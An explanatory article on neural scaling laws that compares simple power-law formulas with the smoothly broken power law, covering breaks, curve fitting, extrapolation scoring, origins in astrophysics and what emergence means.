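# Smoothly broken power laws for scaling curves that bend or reverse

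## Scaling curves, power laws and their limits

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of training data, or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). Researchers fit these formulas to small training runs and use them to predict the performance of larger ones before running them. The standard formula is a power law, which works well for many networks over several orders of magnitude. For other networks, the curve stays flat and then drops, changes slope partway, or gets worse before it improves. For these curves, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a smoothly broken power law, which joins several power laws end to end with gradual transitions, called breaks. Whether the extra constants in this formula are justified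 depends on how well simpler formulas already work.

A scaling curve plots a measure of performance, y, against the quantity that the experimenters increase, x. Usually y is an error rate or a loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce; for a language model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text), so lower is better. The quantity x may be parameters, training examples, compute or training steps. A power law is the relation

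y = b·x^(-c)

with positive constants b and c. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −c. So if both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law plots as a straight line. The converse also holds, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out: a constant slope on logarithmic axes over some interval implies a power law over that interval. It implies nothing about what happens outside it.

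The exponent c determines how much the loss y falls as x increases. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^(-c). For c = 0.1 that factor is about 0.79, so each tenfold increase in x cuts the remaining loss by about 21%. Halving the loss requires multiplying x by 2^(1/c), which is 1,024 for c = 0.1 and about 10 for c = 0.3. Both exponents are realistic. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found exponents of 0.25 to 0.3 for machine translation as training data grew, compared with roughly 0.1 in earlier work on language modelling.

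The constant b only moves the line up or down. When Bansal and colleagues changed the architecture of their translation models or filtered the data differently, b changed but the exponent stayed almost the same. A fixed multiple of extra data could therefore make up for a slightly worse design. If the exponents had differed, the required multiple would have kept growing as the target loss fell.

### Flattening without a break

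A pure power law heads towards zero. Real losses mostly do not, because some of the error is beyond any model's reach: labels are wrong, or the next word of a sentence is open. The usual remedy is to add a limiting value a, the level that y approaches however large x becomes:

y = a + b·x^(-c)

Adding a constant a to a power law, so that the loss is a + bx^(−c), already bends the straight line that the power law makes on logarithmic axes. With a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the loss is 1.1 at x = 1, 0.2 at x = 100, 0.11 at x = 10,000 and 0.101 at x = 1,000,000. The first hundredfold increase in x removes 82% of the loss, the second 45% and the third 8%, so the curve starts out steep and ends almost level. The excess loss, which is the part above 0.1, falls by the same factor of ten each time. Nothing changes around x = 1,000, though someone who saw only the plot might say that scaling had "broken"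 there.

The slope of this curve on logarithmic axes is −c·(1 − a/y), so the curve flattens as y falls towards a. Subtracting a from every measurement restores the straight line, but nobody knows a in advance. If the value subtracted is too small, the line still flattens, and if it is too large, the line bends downward at the end. A wrong estimate of a can therefore cause an apparent change of slope in the excess loss.

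When the observed points lie flat, the curve may have reached its limiting value or may not yet have begun to fall, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The two cases call for opposite decisions about whether to use more compute.

### A bend on logarithmic axes and an inflection on ordinary ones

On ordinary axes, a power law falls steeply at first and then ever more gently, bending the same way throughout. An inflection is a point where a curve starts bending the other way, for instance where its fall stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Logarithmic axes stretch the region near zero and compress large values, so a curve can have an inflection on one kind of axes but not on the other.

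The curve y = 0.1 + (x + 100)^(-0.5) has very different shapes on logarithmic and linear axes. Its value is 0.1995 at x = 1, 0.195 at 10, 0.171 at 100, 0.130 at 1,000 and 0.110 at 10,000. On logarithmic axes, it has a plateau, a drop and another plateau, with an inflection in the middle of the drop. On linear axes, it is steepest at the start and gradually flattens, with no inflection. The initial plateau appears on the logarithmic plot because the x-axis stretches out the small values of x, over which y barely changes.

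Caballero and colleagues base part of their argument on inflections on linear axes. They state that some of the older formulas can have inflections on logarithmic axes. A flat start on a logarithmic plot therefore does not by itself rule out those formulas.

### Four simpler formulas

Most comparisons in this literature use four baselines, labelled M1 to M4 in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). In the table, s is a positive shift, y0 is the performance of random guessing, and α is a nonnegative constant (assumed positive in the last row).

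| Form | Formula | As x shrinks to 0 | As x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(-c) | y grows without limit | y approaches 0 |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(-c) | y grows without limit | y approaches a |
| M3, shifting x | y = a + b·(x + s)^(-c) | y levels off at a + b·s^(-c) | y approaches a |
| M3, shifting 1/x | y = b·(1/x + s)^c | y grows without limit | y levels off at b·s^c |
| M4 | (y − a)/(y0 − y)^α = b·x^(-c) | y levels off at y0 | y approaches a |

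M1 is the plain power law. M2 adds the limiting value and is still the standard choice. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the formula most widely used for language-model pretraining is M2 with two power-law terms, one for parameters and one for data. Papers do not always apply the labels consistently. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues classify the 2020 language-model study by Kaplan and colleagues as M1, while Caballero and colleagues classify it as M2.

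M3 is more confusing because two different formulas share the name. In one, from *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues shifted x by adding a constant s. They plotted the error of image classifiers against training compute on logarithmic axes and found a straight line for over two orders of magnitude, with flattening at both ends. The added constant a accounts for the flattening at the high end. At the low end, the smallest models did better than a power law predicts, since even a model that always picks the most common class gets some answers right. The shift in x caps the error there.

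Bansal and colleagues instead shifted 1/x by s, which flattens the curve at large x. When data is scarce and 1/x is much larger than s, the loss approximately follows a plain power law with exponent c. Once 1/x is much smaller than s, the loss settles at b·s^c, a floor that depends on model size. The crossover is at about x = 1/s. Unlike M2, this formula approaches its floor at the rate 1/x regardless of the earlier exponent, and Bansal and colleagues found that rate when they fitted only their largest datasets.

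Caballero and colleagues write M3 with a shifted x when they review earlier work and with a shifted 1/x (plus a constant) when they analyse it. The 1/x version is the relevant one for their benchmark results, because they took those M3 scores from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who define M3 that way. This version cannot flatten the start of a curve, so a low M3 score on a curve with a flat start is unsurprising.

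Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed M4 after a test in which the true limiting error was known. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data with 20% of the labels flipped, so that no classifier could get its error below 0.2. As the amount of data grew, the error was at first close to that of random guessing, then fell quickly without following a power law. In the final stage, the excess error followed a power law. M2 predicted the error correctly only when every fitted point came from this final stage.

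They wanted a formula that degrades more gracefully, and began with a weighted average of the two extremes, random guessing and the limiting value:

y = (w·y0 + a)/(1 + w), with w = b·x^(-c)

As x grows, the weight w falls from very large values toward zero, so y moves from near y0 to near a. Rearranging gives (y − a)/(y0 − y) = b·x^(-c). Raising the denominator to a fitted power α gives M4, which reduces to M2 when α = 0. For any α, the denominator barely changes once y is close to a, so the excess loss y − a still follows a power law at large x.

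The same shape has since turned up in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model practises on problems and receives rewards for right answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of problems solved, R, as

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R0 the starting performance, A the ceiling, B the steepness and C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived. That is M4 with α = 1, turned upside down for a score that rises. They preferred it to a power law because the fits were more stable, though they also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance out to 100,000.

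### What the four formulas rule out

Two pieces of calculus decide which shapes a formula can take. If a curve reverses direction, its first derivative y′ (the slope on ordinary axes) must change sign. If it has an inflection, its second derivative y″ (the rate at which the slope changes) must change sign. For M1,

y′ = −b·c·x^(-c-1) and y″ = b·c·(c + 1)·x^(-c-2)

Since x is positive, no power of it is zero. The slope is always negative and the second derivative is always positive, so M1 can neither reverse nor have an inflection. The same holds for M2, because differentiating removes the constant a, and for M3 with x shifted to x + s.

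M3 with a shifted 1/x needs a little more work. Its slope is −b·c·x^(-2)·(1/x + s)^(c-1), again always negative, and its second derivative is

y″ = b·c·x^(-4)·(1/x + s)^(c-2)·(c + 1 + 2·s·x)

Every factor is positive if c is positive, a condition that Caballero and colleagues attach to their version of the proof. If c is negative, the formula describes a rising curve, such as accuracy, and if c is below −1, the curve has an inflection at x = (|c| − 1)/(2s), where the last bracket passes through zero. The result therefore covers errors and losses, which are what the benchmarks contain, but it may not hold for a plot of accuracy.

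M4 cannot describe a curve that reverses, whatever its constants. Its equation gives x in terms of y, so each value of y yields exactly one x. A curve that fell and then rose again would pass through some value of y at two different values of x.

M4 can have an inflection point, though. Caballero and colleagues give the case a = 1/4, y0 = 3/4, b = 1, c = 2, α = 1, where solving the equation gives y = 1/4 + (1/2)/(1 + x²). This curve falls slowly from 3/4 at first, then faster until x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where y = 5/8, and then more slowly again.

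That example uses a steep exponent. With α = 1, differentiating shows that M4 has an inflection on linear axes only if c is greater than 1, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that measured exponents are often far below 1. A smaller α relaxes this requirement, because the gap y0 − y grows like x^(c/α) near the start of the curve. Any fit with c larger than α therefore begins level and must have an inflection later. M4 can therefore follow a plateau that ends in a drop, but the same few constants set the length of the plateau, the steepness of the drop and the approach to the limiting value.

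Several observed shapes fall outside these limits or fit them poorly: plateaus followed by sudden improvement; double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again; inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse; and U-shaped scaling, in which they do worse and then recover. These shapes are fairly common in tests of specific skills. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. The other 28 do not all support using a more flexible formula, since some were just noisy or showed no trend, and the horizontal axis was the model's pretraining loss instead of its size. The shape can also depend on the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering task, went up and down in one group's experiments but scaled cleanly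 in another's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that careful metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

### Fitting, extrapolating and keeping score

Fitting a formula means choosing its constants so that the curve passes as close as possible to a set of measured points. Extrapolation means using the fitted curve to predict y at values of x larger than any in that set. To test an extrapolation, researchers set aside their largest-scale measurements, fit the formula to the rest, and compare its predictions with these held-out points. Measurements also vary by chance, because training starts from random numbers and shuffles its data at random. Each repetition of a run with a different random draw is called a seed, and averaging over seeds reduces this variation. In an experiment on addition, Caballero and colleagues averaged over more than 1,000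 seeds per dataset size, which is practical only for very small models.

The usual score is the root mean squared log error, or RMSLE. For N held-out points with observed values y_i and predicted values ŷ_i,

RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ (log y_i − log ŷ_i)² )

RMSLE measures relative error because it compares logarithms. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues illustrate this with a prediction of 1.0 for a true value of 0.99 and a prediction of 0.1 for a true value of 0.099; both give an RMSLE of about 0.01, or 1%. In one of their translation tests, they fitted M1 and M2 on up to 256 million sentence pairs and held out a single point at 512 million. M1 scored 0.26, an error of about 30%, while M2, which adds one constant to M1, scored 0.039, an error of about 4%.

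RMSLE depends on whether performance is measured as error or accuracy, and on how far the curve is extrapolated. If a classifier's true error is 1% and the forecast was 2%, the RMSLE is 0.69, but if the same forecast is scored as accuracy, 98% against 99%, it is 0.01. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues generally fitted the lower half of the range of x and tested on the upper half, so the furthest prediction was at about twice the largest x used for fitting. Over a doubling of x, a power law with exponent 0.1 falls by less than 7%, so a forecast of no change would score below 0.07. Low scores in such a table can therefore reflect a short extrapolation as much as a good formula.

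A close fit is also poor evidence that a curve will extrapolate well, even when the formula is fixed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted five M2 curves to its error rates, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40. The curves nearly coincided over the fitted range, because a steeper power law with a higher limiting value can pass through almost the same points as a shallower one with a lower limiting value. The curve with exponent 0.24 fit best, but the one with exponent 0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion examples. Halving the excess error takes about 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, but less than 6 times as much with 0.40.

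Changing the formula widens the gap further. In reinforcement learning, some groups have replaced the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both formulas account for more than 99% of the variation over the fitted range on average. Both predicted mathematics scores accurately at up to twice the fitted compute, but were less accurate on coding and planning. The ceiling that separates the two formulas typically becomes visible only late in training, at more compute than most groups can afford.

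## The smoothly broken power law

Each of the formulas M1 to M4 has a single power-law exponent. A curve that falls at one rate and then another, or that turns upward, needs several exponents and a rule for moving from one to the next. The simplest construction joins straight lines end to end on logarithmic axes.

### From sharp corners to smooth breaks

Suppose the exponent is c0 up to x = d and c0 + c1 beyond it:

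y = b·x^(-c0) for x up to d

y = b·d^(-c0)·(x/d)^(-(c0 + c1)) for x beyond d

Both expressions equal b·d^(-c0) at x = d, so the two lines meet there. A third segment would start where the second ends and have the exponent c0 + c1 + c2. Caballero and colleagues use this construction to draw the separate segments of a fitted curve.

The two lines can share one expression:

y = b·x^(-c0)·max(1, x/d)^(-c1)

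where max takes the larger of the two numbers. Below d the extra factor is 1 and changes nothing. Above d it multiplies the first power law by (x/d)^(-c1).

The corner is sharp because max switches abruptly. A smooth substitute for max(1, u) is

(1 + u^(1/f))^f

with f positive. For f = 0.1, u goes to the tenth power, which is tiny when u is below 1 and enormous when u is above it. The substitute gives 1.0001 at u = 0.5 and 2.0002 at u = 2, almost exactly what max gives. The largest gap is at u = 1, where the substitute gives 2^0.1, or 1.07, instead of 1. For any f, the result lies between max(1, u) and 2^f times max(1, u). As f shrinks to zero, 2^f shrinks to 1 and the smooth curve closes in on the sharp corner.

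With one such factor for each of n breaks, and a limiting value a, the formula becomes

y = a + b·x^(-c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i·f_i)

where ∏ means the product over i from 1 to n. This is the broken neural scaling law, or BNSL. With no breaks it reduces to M2.

### The constants

| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | The limiting value, provided that the last segment falls |
| b | The height of the curve above a, without any effect on its shape |
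| c0 | The exponent of the first segment |
| c_i | The change in exponent at break i |
| d_i | The location of break i, in the units of x |
| f_i | The width of break i, a pure number |

Every version of the formula has the first three constants, and each break adds three more, so a formula with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants, or six for one break and nine for two. A numerical search fits the constants to the measured points, but the person fitting the curve must choose n.

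A positive c_i makes the next segment fall more steeply, while a negative one makes it shallower or turns it upward. A larger f makes a break more gradual, so "width" is a clearer name for it than "sharpness", which is how Caballero and colleagues describe it. Counting x in thousands instead of units changes b and d but not the exponents or widths.

y eventually approaches the constant a only if the sum of the exponents, c0 + c1 + … + c_n, is positive. If the sum is zero, the curve levels off instead at a + b·d_1^(c_1)·…·d_n^(c_n). If it is negative, y moves away from a without limit.

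The constant b is the height above a that the first segment would have at x = 1. When x counts parameters or training examples, x = 1 is usually far below any measured value. For a curve that starts at the level of random guessing, c0 is zero and b is the gap between random guessing and a. For a score that rises towards a ceiling, such as accuracy, b can be negative, so that y approaches a from below.

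### The local slope

The formula is easier to read through its slope on logarithmic axes. Take natural logarithms, after subtracting a:

ln(y − a) = ln b − c0·ln x − Σ c_i·f_i·ln(1 + e^((ln x − ln d_i)/f_i))

where Σ means the sum over the breaks. As Caballero and colleagues point out, the terms in the sum resemble the softplus function, ln(1 + e^t), a rounded ramp that stays near zero for negative t and grows like t for positive t. Differentiating with respect to ln x cancels each f_i in front and leaves

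slope = −c0 − Σ c_i·S((ln x − ln d_i)/f_i), with S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Each change c_i therefore has almost no effect well below d_i, half its effect at d_i, and almost its full effect well above d_i.

The width of the break follows from S, which reaches 10% at t = −ln 9 and 90% at t = ln 9. The middle 80% of the slope change therefore takes place while ln x grows by 2·f·ln 9 = f·ln 81, which means x grows by a factor of 81^f. This factor is 1.55 for f = 0.1, 9 for f = 0.5 and 81 for f = 1. For f = 2 it is 6,561, a wider range than most scaling experiments cover.

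The same expression determines where a curve rises. Between two well-separated breaks, every earlier switch is on and every later one is off, so the slope is minus the sum of the c's up to that point. If b is positive, the curve rises wherever that sum is negative. With c0 = 0.2, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6, the running sums are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.3, so the curve falls, rises and falls again. The first turn comes slightly before d_1, where the first switch is 40% on and its contribution, −0.5 × 0.4, cancels c0.

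When two breaks are close together, the curve may never reach the exponent that the fitted constants imply for the segment between them. Suppose c0 = 0.1, a break at x = 1,000 adds 0.3 to the exponent, a break at 3,000 removes it, and both have width 0.5. The running sum between the breaks is 0.4, but the slope never gets steeper than −0.25, because the second switch starts to come on before the first has finished.

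These are the slopes of y − a. On a plot of y, the slope is smaller by a factor of 1 − a/y, as it was for M2, and the segments look straight only where y is much larger than a.

### A worked example

Let a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.3, d = 1,000 and f = 0.5. Then 1/f is 2, c1·f is 0.15, and

y = x^(-0.1)·(1 + (x/1000)²)^(-0.15)

At the break, the first factor is 0.501 and the second is 2^(-0.15), or 0.901, so y is about 0.45.

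| x | y, smooth break | y, sharp corner | Slope of the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.794 | −0.100 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 0.631 | −0.103 |
| 333 | 0.551 | 0.559 | −0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.452 | 0.501 | −0.250 |
| 3,000 | 0.318 | 0.323 | −0.370 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.200 | −0.397 |
| 100,000 | 0.079 | 0.079 | −0.400 |

The slope goes from −0.13 to −0.37 between x = 333 and x = 3,000, a ninefold range that contains 80% of the total change. The smooth curve is about 10% below the corner at x = 1,000, and less than 2% below the sharp-cornered curve at x = 333 and x = 3,000. At x = 100, the break has lowered y by only 0.15%, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

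### Sums of power laws and other special cases

Another natural way to give a curve two exponents is to add two power laws:

y = b·x^(-p) + g·x^(-q), with p greater than q

The steeper term dominates at small x and the shallower one at large x. Taking the first term outside a bracket gives

y = b·x^(-p)·(1 + (g/b)·x^(p − q))

which is a BNSL with one break, where c0 = p, c1 = −(p − q), d = (b/g)^(1/(p − q)) and f = 1/(p − q). The break is at the value of x where the two terms are equal.

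A sum of two positive power laws is therefore restricted in two ways. First, its slope can only become shallower or turn upward, so it cannot describe a curve that steepens. Second, the change in slope alone determines the width of the bend. If the exponents differ by 0.5, f must be 2, and if they differ by 0.1, f must be 10, so a small change in slope is always very gradual. In BNSL, f is free, so a small change can also be abrupt. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini et al., 2026) states both restrictions for the general case of several inputs.

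The extra freedom may not always be needed, because the same 2026 paper reports that reversals always seem to follow the two-term sum. If that holds generally, a curve that falls with exponent 0.3 and then rises with exponent 0.3 has a break of width 1/0.6, and the middle 80% of the change in its log-log slope is spread over a 1,500-fold increase in x.

Papers do not always distinguish the two forms. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares methods for training language models, uses the name "broken power law" for a limiting value plus two power laws in compute. M2 had fitted the same data poorly, with predictions too low at small compute and too high at large compute. The steeper exponent was between 0.110 and 0.123, depending on the training method. The other exponent cannot be below zero if the loss keeps falling, so the two differ by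 at most 0.123 and the width is at least 8. By the 81^f rule, 80% of the slope change then takes more than fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. No set of training runs covers that range, so the formula describes part of one long bend rather than two straight segments joined at a break. The choice of formula still greatly affects the limiting value, which was 1.042 in the M2 fit and 0.106 in the fit with two power laws.

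M2 is itself a sum of two power laws if its constant a counts as a power law with exponent zero. It is thus a one-break curve whose width is 1/c. In the earlier example with a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the break is at x = 100, where the limiting value and the remaining excess are both 0.1. For an exponent of 0.1, typical of language models, the width is 10 and the flattening takes nineteen orders of magnitude. Most of the other baselines also turn out to be one-break curves with restrictions on the width:

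| Formula | Limiting value | c0 | c1 | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0 | c | −c | (b/a)^(1/c) | 1/c |
| M3, shifting x | a | 0 | c | s | 1 |
| M3, shifting 1/x | 0 | c | −c | 1/s | 1 |
| M4 with α = 1 | a | 0 | c | b^(1/c) | 1/c |

The table also explains the results about inflections. When a curve starts flat (c0 = 0) and then falls, the initial drop is proportional to x^(1/f). The drop speeds up at first only if 1/f is greater than 1, and this produces an inflection on ordinary axes. M3 with a shifted x fails this condition because its f is fixed at 1. M4 with α = 1 ties f to the exponent, while a one-break BNSL lets the width f and the exponent vary independently, so it can combine a sudden start with a shallow fall.

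### Why a close fit proves little

With enough breaks, the formula can follow any smooth, positive curve over a finite range. On logarithmic axes, straight lines joining points along the curve approximate it. Each corner where two lines meet is a break, with position d_i, change in exponent c_i, and a very small f_i to keep it sharp. Adding more points brings the lines as close to the curve as needed. In the worked example above, lines that each cover a doubling of x stay within 1% of the curve even where it bends most, and halving their length cuts the largest gap to about a quarter.

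Caballero and colleagues concede this. They defend the formula with two empirical findings: a small number of breaks is often enough, and the fitted curves extrapolate well. The first finding is some evidence for the formula, since a formula with one break cannot fit every curve. But the one-break formula has six constants, which is a lot to fit when measurements are expensive. One of their plots shows a language model's score on questions about stories at four context lengths (the amount of text the model takes in at once). They hold out at least one point in every plot, which leaves at most three here for fitting. Infinitely many one-break curves pass through three points, so a close match to them is no evidence for the formula.

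Researchers with few data points may have to drop some of the BNSL's constants. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven dataset sizes from 2,500 to 160,000 materials and three seeds each. They compared four formulas using the AICc, a score that adds a penalty for every fitted constant. Part of the penalty is divided by n − k − 1, where n is the number of points and k the number of constants. With seven points and six constants this divisor is zero, so the AICc is undefined for a full one-break BNSL. The best-scoring formula has only three constants, with no limiting value, a width fixed at 1, and no separate constant for height.

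In that formula, the exponent of the best-known variant of their network rises from 0.15 to 0.42 at about 52,000 materials. By the slope formula, 80% of the change in slope at width 1 is spread over an 81-fold range of dataset sizes, but the datasets cover only a 64-fold range. Over the sizes that Großmann and colleagues used, the fitted slope goes from about −0.16 to −0.35, so the curve has not yet reached the segment that the exponent 0.42 describes. Leaving out the height constant also forces the two extended segments to meet at a loss of exactly 1, so the break's location depends partly on the units of the loss.

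The steepening does not depend on these choices. Großmann and colleagues also drew separate power laws through the first three points and the last three, and the slopes clearly differ. They suggest that a network learns only broad trends from small datasets and picks up the finer details of a material's response from larger ones. Networks with about a million parameters followed a single power law as data grew, but the break appeared in larger networks.

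The errors left after fitting can help show whether a break is missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether they look random or follow a pattern. For example, errors that are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle suggest that the formula has the wrong shape. A change of regime is one possible cause, but a change in the training data mixture or a flaw in the training procedure can leave a similar pattern. Adding a break would remove the pattern in each case without identifying the cause.

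### Origins in astrophysics

Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common, and they describe those formulas as equivalent to their own. One of their examples concerns cosmic rays. The DAMPE satellite measures the energy of electrons and positrons arriving from space. The number of these particles falls roughly as a power of their energy. Ambrosi, An and colleagues (2017), in *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum*, fitted the measurements between 55 and 2,630 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts) with both a single power law and a smoothly broken one. They compared the fits by chi-squared, which adds up the squared errors in units of the measurement uncertainty. For a good fit, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of data points minus the number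 of fitted constants. The single power law had a chi-squared of 70.2 with 20 degrees of freedom, and the broken one had 23.3 with 18.

The exponent changed from 3.09 to 3.92 at about 914 GeV. The break added only two free parameters because Ambrosi and colleagues fixed its smoothness in advance. The uncertainty is 0.01 for the first exponent and 0.20 for the second, since the lowest energy band in the fit contains 65,860 particles and the highest only 12. Scaling curves have the same imbalance because the largest training runs cost the most, so there are fewer of them. Another space telescope, Fermi-LAT, had not detected the break. Ambrosi and colleagues suggest that more contamination from other particles or a less precise energy measurement may have hidden it.

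The form is common enough in astronomy to have a standard software version. The documentation of Astropy's *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D*, part of a Python library for astronomers, defines it as

y = A·(x/x_b)^(-α1)·{½·[1 + (x/x_b)^(1/Δ)]}^((α1 − α2)·Δ)

This is BNSL with one break and no limiting value, where c0 = α1, c1 = α2 − α1, d = x_b and f = Δ. The factor of one half makes A the height of the curve at the break, which is easier to check against a plot than BNSL's b. According to the documentation, the slope changes roughly between x_b / 10^Δ and x_b × 10^Δ. By the slope formula, 82% of the change falls in that range, which agrees with the 81^f rule.

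Multiplying several smooth breaks together is not new either. Granot and Sari, in *The Shape of Spectral Breaks in GRB Afterglows*, did so about two decades before BNSL for the fading glow that follows a gamma-ray burst, an intense flash from a distant explosion. The brightness of the glow at different frequencies forms three to five power-law segments. Each additional break multiplies their formula by

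(1 + (ν/ν_b)^(s·(β1 − β2)))^(-1/s)

where ν is the frequency, ν_b the break frequency, β1 and β2 the slopes on either side and s the sharpness. Setting c = β1 − β2 and f = 1/(s·(β1 − β2)) turns this into the BNSL factor.

Unlike the constants in a BNSL, the slopes and sharpness in Granot and Sari's formula come from a physical model of fast electrons in a magnetic field. Each break marks a physical threshold, such as the frequency below which the glowing gas becomes opaque. A spectrum with three breaks therefore generally has five free constants, compared with twelve for a BNSL with the same number of breaks. Granot and Sari also present the product of several breaks as a practical recipe, which they did not derive rigorously and which is accurate only when the breaks are far apart.

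Granot and Sari's results give two reasons for caution when fitting such curves. At one of the eleven breaks, the standard smooth shape fitted poorly because its logistic switch requires the slope to change steadily in one direction, and there it did not. At another, a physically motivated alternative formula had fitted better than the standard shape for an explosion in gas of uniform density, with an error of 2.63% against 6.78%. But when the surrounding gas thinned out with distance, the alternative was off by 25% and the standard shape by about 1%. They concluded that the alternative's earlier success had been accidental.

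### From transfer learning to BNSL

A one-break formula had also appeared in research on neural networks. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them, which means that they continued the training on a smaller set of Python code. To measure what the earlier training was worth, they asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When fine-tuning data was scarce, this amount, D_T, followed a power law in both the number of parameters N and the amount of fine-tuning data D_F:

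D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β

with α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Near the end of the paper, they put D_T in place of the dataset size in an older formula for models trained from scratch. The result, their equation 6.1, is

L = [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/(k·(D_F)^α·N^β)]^(α_D)

where L is the loss and N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are constants of the older formula. If D_F stays fixed, the bracket is a sum of two powers of N. Such a sum has one break, and raising it to the power α_D changes its slopes but keeps the single break. One segment has the exponent α_N and the other β·α_D.

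This fits what Hernandez and colleagues observed. With a fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while models pretrained on text kept improving at a slower rate. But they offered equation 6.1 only as a potential unified law. They had not found a good formula for their models trained from scratch, and a formula for the overall loss after fine-tuning would have depended on one.

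Caballero and colleagues note that equation 6.1 with an added limiting value is as flexible as a BNSL with one break, but that Hernandez and colleagues did not fit it to data or recognise it as a smoothly broken power law, and that its break applies only to the number of parameters. They extended this work by allowing any number of breaks, putting other quantities such as data, compute and training steps on the x-axis, and testing extrapolations on a large collection of tasks. Others have since used the formula as a standard of comparison. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, fitted one-break versions of BNSL and of its 2026 extension to results from networks of up to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on networks of 4 and 8 billion.

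Caballero and colleagues think it fairly likely that some variant of the smoothly broken power law is the true form of scaling for many, perhaps all, systems that involve neural networks. Unlike Granot and Sari, they have no physical model that predicts the slopes or the locations of the breaks. Since the formula can match almost any observed curve, the evidence for their view has to come from data points that were not used in the fit.

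## Plateaus followed by sudden improvement

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random has an error of 0.75. Small models may stay at that level over a wide range of sizes before the error drops. BNSL needs one break for this shape. With c0 = 0 and b = y0 − a, where y0 is the random-guess error, the formula becomes

y = a + (y0 − a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c1·f)

The number of options determines y0, so there are four constants to fit instead of six. The table shows the error for y0 = 0.75 and a = 0.05, with three choices of c1 and f.

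| x/d | c1 = 3, f = 0.1 | c1 = 1, f = 0.1 | c1 = 1, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.686 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.703 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.400 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.120 | 0.114 |
| Growth in x between 10% and 90% of the drop | 2.3-fold | 9.4-fold | 81-fold |

A sudden improvement needs both a small f, which makes the fall start abruptly, and a large c1, which makes it finish quickly. Even with a perfectly sharp corner, going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes a 9^(1/c1)-fold increase in x, which is ninefold for c1 = 1 and about 3.5 billion-fold for c1 = 0.1.

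When the break is sharp, d marks the start of the fall rather than its middle. At x = d, the error has completed 19% of its drop in the first column and 7% in the second. On linear axes, any curve of this kind with f below 1 is steepest at its inflection, x = d·((1/f − 1)/(1 + c1))^f, which is 1.08d in the first column and 1.16d in the second. At half of d, the first curve is only 0.0002 below random guessing, much less than the 0.014 or so by which chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question test. A plateau can also hide changes if scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions and cancel.

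### Emergence defined by breaks

Researchers often call such jumps in language models emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Under a fuller version of their definition, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), performance also stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises well above random, and a scaling law fitted to small models would not have predicted the rise.

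Caballero and colleagues apply the words "emergent", "breakthrough" and "phase transition" to any scaling curve with at least one break. In their account, the most extreme cases combine a large change in exponent with a small break width, as in their experiment on four-digit addition.

This definition excludes very little. Caballero and colleagues say that it covers essentially every plot in their paper. It also covers curves on which improvement slows or reverses, where no new ability appears. The number of breaks is not unique either. M2 has no breaks if its limiting value is a, but the same curve has one if the limiting value is zero. Counting the fewest breaks that fit would settle that case, but the count would still depend on how noisy the measurements are and how wide a range they cover.

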